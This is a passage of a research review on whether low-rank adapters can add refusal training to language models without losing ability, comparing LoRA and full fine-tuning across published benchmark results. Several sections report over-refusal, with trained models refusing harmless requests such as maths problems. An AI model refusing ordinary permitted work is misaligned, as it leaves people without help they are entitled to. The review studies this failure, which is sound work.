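# Can safety behaviour be isolated in a low-rank adapter? LoRA refusal training and the orthogonal-subspace claim

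## What the claim says and the concepts it uses

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trainable addition to a model whose own weights stay frozen. In 2025, two research groups reported that confining refusal training to such an adapter avoids most of the tax. One group's explanation was that the adapter's changes lie in a subspace of the weights perpendicular to the one that carries general ability. The practical result could hold even if this explanation is wrong, so each needs its own evidence. Nearly all the existing evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters.

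The tax can be large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, and trained all of its weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. The share of harmful answers to test questions fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. A second training set, with long written reasoning before each answer, lowered accuracy only to 56.3% but left the share of harmful answers at 30.8%. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed another remedy in *SAVeR²*. They define the tax as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks after safety training, and count it as zero if the score rises.

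The usual remedy is to mix general-purpose examples into the safety data. The developer then has to find the right kind and number of examples, and may have to do so again whenever testers discover new attacks. An adapter that needed only safety data would make this search unnecessary. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, a Peking University study, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that such an adapter is possible for instruction-tuned models, and attribute the result to a safety subspace "largely orthogonal" to the model's own. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, a UCLA study, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue the same for reasoning models, but their explanation relies more on how many dimensions each ability needs.

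### How a low-rank adapter works

Much of the arithmetic inside a language model consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Full fine-tuning may change every entry of every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original matrix W0 and training only a correction of a restricted form:

W = W0 + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B is a d by r matrix and A is an r by k matrix. The developer picks the rank r in advance, usually a small number, and a constant α that scales the correction. A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the original count. B starts at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

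After training, the developer can add ΔW into W0 once and run the model at its normal speed. Subtracting ΔW recovers W0, and the developer can then add a different adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each layer of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, at rank 4. This shrank the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Very low ranks were often enough. On a test of turning questions into database queries, adapters on the same two matrices reached 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Hu and colleagues did not expect low ranks to work for every task, and gave a task in a language absent from the original training as a likely exception.

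*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review of the method, says that freezing the original weights reduces forgetting. Freezing by itself guarantees only that the developer can recover the original model. While the adapter is attached, every input passes through W0 + ΔW, and a badly chosen ΔW can damage any of the model's abilities.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of a harmful request and a safe answer, which is mostly a refusal. For each pair, training raises the probability that the model assigns to the safe answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If q is the request and s1, s2, … are the tokens of the answer, the quantity to minimise is the average over the data set of

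−Σ log P(si | q, s1, …, si−1)

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) gives this as the standard loss and notes that a model trained with it struggles to stop a harmful answer once it has started one. This happens because words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" nearly always come within the first few tokens of a safe answer.

With safety-only data, the loss doesn't penalise damage to a model's mathematics or coding ability, or reward answering harmless questions. A model that refused every request could therefore reach a very low loss. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reported that a small set of safety examples greatly improved open models, but too many made them overly cautious. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes the typical failure, in which models reject harmless requests because they resemble unsafe ones.

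Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of safety. Sun and colleagues ask that a reasoning model identify malicious intent explicitly, keep harmful material out of its written reasoning even when it refuses, and give an answer that agrees with that reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the broader aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless. A model with a safety adapter could refuse every harmful request and still be dishonest, or write out dangerous details before refusing. Most results on "safety adapters" cover refusals and the rate of unsafe answers.

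### Rank, singular directions and orthogonality

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A rank-1 matrix takes the component of the input along one direction and produces a proportional output along one output direction. A rank-8 matrix is a sum of eight rank-1 matrices. LoRA's formula therefore limits the update to at most r pairs of input and output directions, whatever the size of the weight matrix.

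The singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as USVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of S holds the factor by which W stretches each input direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. By convention, the pair with the largest factor comes first. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some chosen directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

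A three-dimensional example shows why this might matter for safety. Suppose W0 multiplies the first coordinate by 5, the second by 2 and the third by 0. The third axis is then the null space of W0, the set of inputs that the matrix maps to zero. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give (5, 2, 0). Now suppose a rank-1 update adds three times the third coordinate to the first output. The input (1, 1, 0) still gives (5, 2, 0), because its third coordinate is 0, but (1, 1, 1) now gives (8, 2, 0). If ordinary requests lay in the plane of the first two axes and harmful requests also had a third component, the update would change only how the model treats harmful requests.

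Suppose the update's input direction instead lies halfway between the second and third axes. The input (1, 1, 0), which represents an ordinary request, has a component of about 0.71 along that direction, so the update changes its output from (5, 2, 0) to about (7.12, 2, 0).

The orthogonality claim applies the same idea to matrices with thousands of dimensions. Mou and colleagues write VΔ for the main input directions of the safety update and V0 for those of the original weights. They state the condition as VΔᵀV0 ≈ 0, meaning that each direction in one set is nearly perpendicular to each direction in the other. The toy example makes this separation look cleaner than it is, because real weight matrices typically have full rank, as Hu and colleagues note, and so don't completely ignore any input direction the way the toy matrix ignores the third axis. In practice V0 holds only the few strongest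 directions of W0, and the weaker ones still affect the output.

### Four statements in one claim

The claim that LoRA isolates safety combines four statements:

1. A low-rank update is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests.
2. The update leaves the model's other abilities intact.
3. It does so because its subspace is orthogonal to the subspace of general capability.
4. The adapter works as a module that a developer can add, stack with others and remove.

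An adapter that made a model refuse everything would satisfy the first statement but not the second. The second concerns test scores before and after training, and it can be true for reasons that have little to do with angles. The update may be small, training may have stopped early, or the ability being tested may tolerate a lot of disturbance. Good scores therefore do not favour orthogonality over these other explanations.

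The third statement contains both a measurement and a causal claim. The subspaces might be nearly perpendicular without that being the reason the abilities survive. A convincing test would change the overlap, hold the rest of the training fixed, and measure whether the abilities decline. Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat interference between safety updates and capability-supporting directions as only one source of the tax, alongside data curation, refusal calibration and optimizer settings. A model that refuses too readily could also score lower on a harmless benchmark even if its update were orthogonal to every direction measured.

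Part of the fourth statement follows from arithmetic, since subtracting ΔW returns W0. Whether adapters work when stacked has to be tested, because two adapters trained separately add up to an update that was not evaluated in either training run, and an adapter trained on top of an earlier one may depend on it.

### Where the idea came from

The concern that alignment training reduces a model's abilities is older than the adapters. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this loss, called the alignment tax, to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) described the tax as forgetting, because a 3-billion-parameter model lost abilities from its original training as it learned from human feedback. Averaging the weights from before and after that feedback training gave one of the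 best compromises between alignment and retained ability among the methods compared.

Forgetting of this kind is the central problem of continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. In 2020, Farajtabar and colleagues introduced orthogonal gradient descent, which restricts each new step to directions perpendicular to the gradients of earlier tasks. A gradient is the direction in which a loss changes fastest, so a small perpendicular step leaves the earlier losses almost unchanged. But the method has to store the earlier tasks' gradients, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights.

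Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, used adapters to avoid the storage problem. Their method, O-LoRA, gives each task its own adapter, freezes the earlier ones, and uses their directions in place of the missing gradients. It multiplies the direction matrix of each old adapter by that of the new one and adds the squared entries of the product to the training loss, which pushes the new adapter towards orthogonality with the old ones.

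One of their experiments also shows that freezing a model's original weights does not guarantee that it keeps its earlier abilities. They began with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, tuned to follow instructions, that scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. They then trained it on a series of text-classification tasks in three ways, keeping the original weights frozen each time. Its MMLU score fell to 33.6% with the orthogonality term, 28.6% with separate adapters but no such term, and 23.3% with ordinary sequential LoRA training.

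The penalty helps only where adapters would otherwise overlap. On an image-classification benchmark, *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found no significant gain from O-LoRA over plain LoRA (p = 0.73). The plain adapters were already about 60 degrees apart, and the penalty barely changed that angle.

Mou and colleagues cite O-LoRA and propose treating safety as one more domain, like medicine or law. The analogy overlooks two differences. O-LoRA makes adapters orthogonal to one another, whereas the safety claim concerns an adapter and the original weights. O-LoRA also enforces orthogonality with a term in the loss, while the safety claim is that ordinary LoRA training produces it without one. *SafeAnchor* (2026) notes that O-LoRA prevents interference between tasks but has no mechanism for preserving a property such as refusal.

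The original LoRA paper includes a measurement that comes closer to the safety claim. Hu and colleagues took a weight matrix from the middle of GPT-3 and calculated how much of it lay along the directions of a rank-4 adapter. The result was 0.32, compared with 21.67 along the matrix's own four strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The adapter therefore lay mostly outside the main directions of the original weights, but it overlapped with those weights more than random directions did. The adapter was for an ordinary language task, so a small overlap with the strongest directions is not specific to safety.

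The idea also draws on evidence that refusal needs few dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that deleting one direction from a model's activations, the intermediate vectors it computes, largely disables refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected a low-rank update to be enough because of the 2024 finding and similar results on weights. This evidence supports the first of the four statements. It doesn't show how those few dimensions are oriented relative to the ones that carry mathematics or coding, which the third statement depends on.

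## Training comparisons on instruction-tuned models

The most direct evidence that an adapter can add safety with little downside comes from training runs that Mou and colleagues published in October 2025. Their paper also includes a derivation, weight measurements and a three-round training experiment, but the practical claim depends mainly on a comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning. They ran this comparison on four open models already tuned to follow instructions: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

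### Data, methods and tests

The safety data came from SafeEdit, a collection of harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Its training set has 4,050 examples, covering nine kinds of harm and 15 kinds of attack. Each request comes with a safe answer and an unsafe one. GPT-4 wrote the safe answers, and SafeEdit's makers used a classifier to find bad ones and corrected them by hand.

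Refusal training used only the requests and the safe answers. The unsafe answers made a second method possible, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. If q is the request, s the safe answer and u the unsafe one, DPO minimises the average of

−log σ(β[log(P(s | q)/P0(s | q)) − log(P(u | q)/P0(u | q))])

Here P is the probability the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, and P0 is the probability a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it. β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the safe answer over the unsafe one grows relative to the original model's.

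For each method, Mou and colleagues trained every model in three ways:

- full fine-tuning on the safety data alone
- full fine-tuning on the safety data plus 12,000 general-purpose examples
- LoRA on the safety data alone

The general-purpose examples for refusal training came from OpenOrca, a large set of varied tasks with answers written by GPT-4. For DPO, the general-purpose examples were pairs of answers, one more helpful than the other. The adapters had rank 8 on the smaller models and rank 16 on Qwen2.5-14B.

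The safety tests were WildJailbreak, SG-Bench and SALAD-Bench, three collections of harmful and jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, a classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share labelled unsafe. The four tests of general ability were MMLU, which tests knowledge; MT-Bench, 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10; MATH-500, 500 competition mathematics problems; and HumanEval, 164 programming tasks.

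### What the adapters achieved

The table gives Mou and colleagues' refusal-training results for the three smaller models. Attack success is measured on WildJailbreak, the safety test on which the adapters did worst.

| Model | Training | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (original) | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
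| | Full, mixed data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (original) | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| | Full, mixed data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None (original) | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
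| | Full, mixed data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| | LoRA, safety only | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the LoRA adapter cut attack success from 40.05% to 7.80% and lost one point on MATH-500 (five of 500 questions). Full fine-tuning on the same data cut attack success to 0.05% but lost almost 11 points on MATH-500. LoRA did best on Llama-3.1-8B, where attack success fell to 0.45% and the MATH-500 score dropped by one question.

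The adapter also did well against full fine-tuning on mixed data, which is closer to what a developer would do. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the adapter was safer than the mixed-data model on all three safety tests and scored higher on all four ability tests.

Mistral-7B lost more capability with its adapter. MMLU fell from 56.81% to 53.36% and MT-Bench from 6.55 to 6.20. The MMLU drop is too large to be noise on a test with about 14,000 questions. The mixed-data model scored higher than the adapter on both MMLU and MATH-500 but was much less safe. Qwen2.5-14B also lost more capability than Qwen2.5-7B. Its adapter lowered attack success from 29.55% to 6.10%, MATH-500 from 74.8% to 71.0% and MMLU from 75.49% to 73.25%. With only four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, it's hard to tell whether the loss grows with model size. Mistral-7B was the least safe model at the start, so perhaps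 training had to change it the most, but Qwen2.5-14B started out safer than Qwen2.5-7B and still lost more.

Small differences on MATH-500 are weak evidence in either direction. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 70% is about two points. Mou and colleagues also sampled the answers with some randomness and reported only one score for each model. The measured loss on Qwen2.5-7B was one point, but the true loss could easily be zero or three.

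DPO preserved abilities better than refusal training but gave less protection. On Qwen2.5-7B, the DPO adapter kept every ability score within 1% of the original, but the attack success rate was still 29.40%. On Mistral-7B, the rate was 40.00%. So LoRA alone doesn't produce a safe model, and the favourable results come from combining LoRA with refusal training.

Full fine-tuning with DPO sometimes came close to the refusal-trained adapter. On Qwen2.5-14B, the safety-only version scored 74.0% on MATH-500 and 8.26 on MT-Bench, compared with 71.0% and 7.97 for the adapter. It did worse on MMLU and HumanEval, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it 12.05% of the time, about twice the adapter's rate.

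### Data mixing and rank

Mou and colleagues also tested how the choice of general-purpose data affects full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the SafeEdit examples mixed with each of three datasets in turn, LIMA (a small set of carefully chosen questions and answers), UltraChat (machine-generated conversations) and OpenOrca. LIMA gave the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of ability. OpenOrca gave the smallest loss of ability, with a smaller gain in safety than LIMA.

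They attribute this to the developer's choice of data, but the amount of data also differed. They used 10,000 examples each from OpenOrca and UltraChat, while LIMA has only 1,030. The LIMA mixture was therefore about four-fifths safety data, while the OpenOrca mixture was less than a third. The higher share of refusals could explain LIMA's result even if its examples were no different in quality or type.

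The second experiment held the safety data at about 4,000 examples and added 4,000, 8,000, 12,000, 16,000 or 20,000 general-purpose examples from OpenOrca. Adding more general-purpose data preserved more ability but gave less protection against jailbreaks. One would expect this if the general-purpose examples, in which the model always complies, partly counteract the refusals.

The main comparison lacks two runs that would help to interpret it. The first is LoRA on mixed data, which would show whether general-purpose examples recover the ability that Mistral-7B lost, or make its adapter less safe. The second is full fine-tuning on OpenOrca alone, which would show whether OpenOrca itself damages the model's mathematics. Adding 12,000 OpenOrca examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score only from 60.4% to 61.4%, far below the original 71.2%. OpenOrca may have held the score down, for instance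 by replacing the model's usual way of working through a problem with GPT-4's. If so, the mixed-data model is a weak baseline for the adapter, and a mixture with better mathematics data might have done much better.

Rank mattered only slightly. Very high ranks weakened the safety gain, and very low ranks reduced general ability somewhat more than other ranks did. The larger reduction at low ranks is surprising if a smaller subspace is supposed to interfere less. A likely reason is the factor α/r that scales the adapter. Mou and colleagues report α = 16, and if they kept α fixed while changing the rank, the factor was 4 at rank 4 and 0.8 at rank 20. Low-rank adapters would then have had a larger multiplier, which could explain both their stronger effect on safety and their greater reduction in general ability. To isolate the effect of rank, an experiment would have to adjust α so that the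 updates stayed about the same size.

### Unequal safety and unequal training

The main comparison on Qwen2.5-7B is between an adapter with 7.80% attack success and a fully trained model with 0.05%. The fully trained model lost more ability but also became much safer. It might have lost far less if its training had stopped when attack success reached 7.80%. Mou and colleagues report only one result for each method. A fair comparison would train each method at several strengths, plot safety against ability, and compare the curves at the same level of safety.

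The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differed, at 1e-5 for LoRA and 1e-6 for full fine-tuning. The researchers say that higher rates caused severe forgetting in full fine-tuning, while lower ones made LoRA learn too slowly. Using different rates is reasonable, since the two methods adjust different sets of numbers and a common rate would be no fairer. But their explanation also shows that forgetting depends on the rate. An even lower rate for full fine-tuning, or fewer passes through the data, might have brought its results closer to the adapter's.

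The results on Llama-3.1-8B partly answer this objection. The adapter and full fine-tuning were nearly equal in measured safety, at 0.45% and 0.05%, but full fine-tuning lost 13.2 points on MATH-500 and the adapter lost 0.2. Mistral-7B's two safety-only versions were also almost equal on SG-Bench, at 0.06% for the adapter and 0.02% for full fine-tuning, but the adapter scored 6.20 on MT-Bench and full fine-tuning scored 3.08. The gaps in measured safety can't account for differences this large.

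The difference could still come from how far the training went. Attack success can't fall below zero, so once a model refuses nearly every attack, further training barely changes it. Two models near 0% may differ a lot in how readily they refuse other requests. The classifier also counts any answer without harmful content as safe, even a useless one. Mistral-7B after full DPO on safety data had an attack success rate of 0.05% on WildJailbreak, but its MT-Bench score was 2.04 and its programming score had fallen by almost half.

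The mixed-data comparison is less open to this objection because the adapter was the safer model there, but the choice of mixture is a weakness. Together, the runs are fairly good evidence that LoRA on safety data is a better choice than full fine-tuning at these settings. They don't establish that low rank is the reason, because none of them tested a lighter form of full fine-tuning.

### What the MMLU scores measure

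The most striking result in the table is Llama-3.1-8B's drop on MMLU from 54.48% to 9.34% after full fine-tuning on safety data. Lost knowledge alone can't explain a score this low, because a model that picked letters at random would still get about 25%. Either most answers didn't begin with a usable letter, or the model chose wrong letters far more often than it would by chance.

The scoring rule makes the first explanation much more likely. Mou and colleagues asked each model for a letter and counted an answer as correct only if it started with the right letter. An apology would count as wrong, and so would a correct answer that began with an explanation.

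Several of their other results support this reading. After full DPO on safety data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.83% on MMLU, but its MATH-500 score stayed at 45.8% and its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.43 to 7.37. It would be strange for a model to lose four-fifths of its knowledge without getting worse at mathematics. They also print this model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and the answer is both wrong and not in the required format. The refusal-trained model with 9.34% on MMLU still solved 66.28% of the programming tasks, down from 68.63%.

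The rule also seems to have scored the original model too low, at 54.48%. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured 69.14% on MMLU for the same Llama-3.1-8B, almost 15 points higher. A starting score that was too low would explain why fine-tuning on mixed data raised it to 63.41%. OpenOrca builds on an earlier collection of instruction-following tasks, so it could have taught the model to give its answer in the expected form. It's unlikely that 12,000 such examples taught the model enough new facts to raise its score by nine points.

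The distinction between a model that won't answer and one that doesn't know matters for the orthogonality claim, though it may not matter much to a user, who gets no useful answer either way. If the fully trained models mostly refused or changed their answer format, their low scores aren't evidence that training overwrote the directions that carry general ability. That ability might still be there and reappear with a different prompt.

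Refusals may also explain some of the losses on MATH-500 and MT-Bench. Mou and colleagues inspected the fully trained models' answers and found that the models "frequently over-refuse benign instructions". They give no count, so the share of these losses that comes from refusals is unknown.

### How refusal data cause over-refusal

Mou and colleagues also do not report an over-refusal benchmark for the adapters. The usual tests, such as XSTest, consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, like a question about how to kill a computer process. High scores on MATH-500 and MMLU show that a model still answers mathematics and exam questions, but they are weak evidence of how it handles questions on medicines, crime or computer security, where a false refusal is most likely. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, but Mou and colleagues used it only to report the share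 of unsafe answers.

Safety-only data are repetitive, which is a good reason to expect over-refusal from training on them. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this repetition partly by entropy, which is higher when a text draws more evenly on a larger vocabulary. Answers in the WildJailbreak training data had an entropy of 9.18, against 12.05 for ordinary instruction data. In bits, these values are equivalent to drawing evenly on about 580 and 4,200 tokens, respectively. Only 4.8% of the two-word sequences in the safety answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in the ordinary ones. Two other safety datasets fell in between.

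The requests in these datasets vary, but the answers are nearly all alike. A model can therefore lower the loss either by learning what makes a request harmful or by making "I'm sorry, but" more likely after any request, and safety-only data don't penalise the second solution. Liu and colleagues also found that models assign unusually high probability to the safety answers, which they interpret as memorisation of standard phrases.

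To test the effect on behaviour, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples with different shares of safety data and counted false refusals on XSTest. The false refusal rate was 63% with no safety data, rose to 84% at a 40% share, dipped to 81% at 70%, and reached 97% when all the examples were safety data. The starting rate of 63% is very high for a model trained without safety examples, so something other than the safety data must have caused much of the problem. The model has only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers don't say that they used LoRA.

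Their own explanation, which concerns the geometry of the model's activations, is harder to assess. They add a term to the loss that reduced false refusals. In the abstract they describe it as a penalty on activations that vary mostly along a few directions, but the formula they give rewards such activations. The link between repetitive answers and false refusals doesn't depend on this explanation.

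Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested more directly what models learn from harmful requests. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama-3-8B whose developer had removed its refusals turned down 3.63% of these harmless requests before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. After that training, it also refused 96.39% of a much looser set of rewrites that dropped many of the original details. The model had evidently learned to refuse based on ordinary features of the requests, such as their topic or the phrase "Can you help me".

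Adding general-purpose data didn't necessarily fix this. With about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, the same model refused 95.75% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. It had refused none of them before. These refusals would have made its GSM8K score collapse even if its mathematical ability were intact. Mou and colleagues' benchmark results have the same ambiguity. When Xue and colleagues replaced Alpaca with 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones, refusals on GSM8K fell to 0.99%. The model still refused 59.21% of a set of difficult look-alike requests, and attacks succeeded slightly more often.

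Mou and colleagues varied the source and quantity of general-purpose data in the training mixture, and found that safety always traded off against ability. They didn't try harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, such requests worked far better than a general dataset almost 90 times as large.

Neither of these studies shows whether an adapter over-refuses less than a fully trained model, and Xue and colleagues don't say whether they trained an adapter or the full model. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, starting from models without instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless ones that sounded harmful. The two rates rose together throughout training.

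In Lu and colleagues' explanation, training on a request x with answer y changes the probability of y after another request x′ roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x), which they calculate from the gradients of the model's outputs for the two requests. If both requests push the weights in similar directions, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other. They tracked this similarity on 25 harmful, 25 harmful-sounding and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between the harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high from the start, and training hardly changed it.

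A low-rank adapter doesn't remove this problem, since it can refuse one request and answer the other only if it can distinguish them. The adapters of Mou and colleagues might still over-refuse less than these, because they began from instruction-tuned models and used a learning rate ten times lower. They might instead over-refuse more, because their training included no harmless examples. An XSTest score for each adapter would largely settle the question.

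### Independent comparisons

No one appears to have repeated Mou and colleagues' experiment with the same data, models and settings. Two studies from 2026 are similar enough to compare, and both found larger losses with LoRA.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the original experiment, on a dataset of jailbreaks called JailJudge. They used full fine-tuning once and LoRA once, as a step towards a different method. The LoRA adapter raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 99%. It appeared to do little harm on the kinds of test that Mou and colleagues used. GSM8K fell from 82.79% to 82.56%, MMLU from 69.14% to 67.28%, and a programming test by 2.4 points.

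Results on two other benchmarks were very different. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the adapter's score fell from 68.29% to 31.42%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, it fell from 81.65% to 45.79%. Full fine-tuning did worse on both, at 20.03% and 35.01%, but left MMLU unchanged. LoRA therefore did less damage than full fine-tuning on the tests that showed the most damage, but it was far from preserving the model's abilities.

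Such large drops, with mathematics scores nearly intact, suggest that the adapter changed how the model responds to certain kinds of prompt, perhaps making it refuse or ignore the required format. Mou and colleagues' adapters may not have had the same fault, because their training data were different. Their Llama adapter scored 7.31 on MT-Bench, against 7.43 for the original model, and a model that had stopped following instructions would probably have scored lower. But they ran neither IFEval nor BIG-Bench Hard, and Zhou and colleagues' results show that MMLU, mathematics and programming scores can fail to reveal a serious loss.

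The other study, *CLEAR* (2026), trained Llama-3-8B on the same data with an adapter and with full fine-tuning. It found that an always-on adapter reduced GSM8K accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning did but caused fewer false refusals on XSTest.

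## Training comparisons on reasoning models

Reasoning models are a harder test of safety adapters than instruction-tuned models because they write out long reasoning before they answer, and training on short refusals can disrupt that reasoning even if it leaves their knowledge intact. The main evidence on the size of the loss in reasoning ability comes from Huang and colleagues, who called it the "safety tax".

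### The cost of training every weight

Huang and colleagues tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three started as the same instruction-tuned Qwen model and learned to reason from different data. The researchers trained every weight of each model on 1,000 harmful questions, with five passes through the data.

"Safety Tax" compares safety training on two datasets, each used separately. DirectRefusal, created for the paper, puts the same thought before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain gives long, question-specific reasoning before each answer.

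DirectRefusal erased most or all of the gains the models had made from reasoning training. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 58.59% to 35.35% for s1.1, from 55.56% to 40.40% for the DeepSeek model and from 49.49% to 34.85% for LIMO. The Qwen model that all three were built on scored 40.40%. On MATH-500, s1.1 fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, well below the Qwen model's 65.2%.

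SafeChain hurt reasoning less than DirectRefusal did, but it left the models less safe. The DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's answers, written by another DeepSeek model, resembled its own.

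Both groups found a large safety tax, but its exact size is uncertain. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, by Yingsha Xie and colleagues, also reports results for s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal. The model's GPQA score was almost identical, at 35.4%, but its MATH-500 score was 74.4% instead of 48.8%. Differences in how the two groups generated or graded the answers may account for the gap.

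### Plotting whole training runs

Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept the DirectRefusal data and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. Their study, published in July 2025 and revised in 2026, covers three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They measured safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, and on BeaverTails, the source of Huang and colleagues' test questions.

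The reasoning benchmarks were GPQA, the 2024 AIME (30 competition mathematics problems) and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Results are averaged over eight sampled answers to each reasoning question.

They also saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every pass through the data, which gave five for full fine-tuning and ten for LoRA, and plotted each one's safety against its accuracy. Unlike Mou and colleagues' single end points, this plot lets readers compare the methods at the same level of safety and see whether full fine-tuning reached a good compromise before further training worsened it. The best compromises form the Pareto frontier, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

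Full fine-tuning made the models safe but less accurate. LoRA produced checkpoints that did well on both measures, even with rank-1 adapters on only the MLP layers, the parts of the network that transform each token's vector separately. On the 7B model, the best LoRA checkpoints scored higher than the original model on every reasoning test and about 0.03 lower than full fine-tuning on safety, which was measured from 0 to 1. On the 14B model, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning but slightly and consistently less accurate than the original model.

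The apparent gains on the 7B model probably aren't real. Picking the best of ten checkpoints using the same test that is then used to report its score tends to inflate that score. The effect matters most on AIME, where one question is worth 3.3 points. LoRA also had twice as many checkpoints to choose from as full fine-tuning.

A more serious weakness is the learning rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5e-5 for both methods, which is 50 times the rate Mou and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning after finding that higher rates caused severe forgetting. The plots therefore show full fine-tuning at only one, rather high, rate, and a lower one might have produced a much better frontier.

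The first checkpoint may also come too late. On the 14B model, one pass through 1,000 examples in batches of eight takes 125 steps. Xie and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 38.0% to 87.9% for the 7B version of s1.1. Training on more data did more harm to reasoning accuracy, which fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. They didn't report reasoning scores for the ten-example model, which is the obvious alternative to an adapter because it needs so little training.

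Some of the measured loss also comes from refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention in an appendix that the fully trained model often refused programming tasks. The usual test software starts the model's answer with a sentence promising a Python script, which leads such a model to write code instead of refusing. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it also made reasoning models skip their reasoning.

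They suspect that it explains an earlier SafeChain result, in which a fully fine-tuned model did well at programming and the original reasoning model did badly. If they are right, full fine-tuning left much of the programming ability intact but hidden by refusals, as it may have in Mou and colleagues' models.

### Which weights have to change

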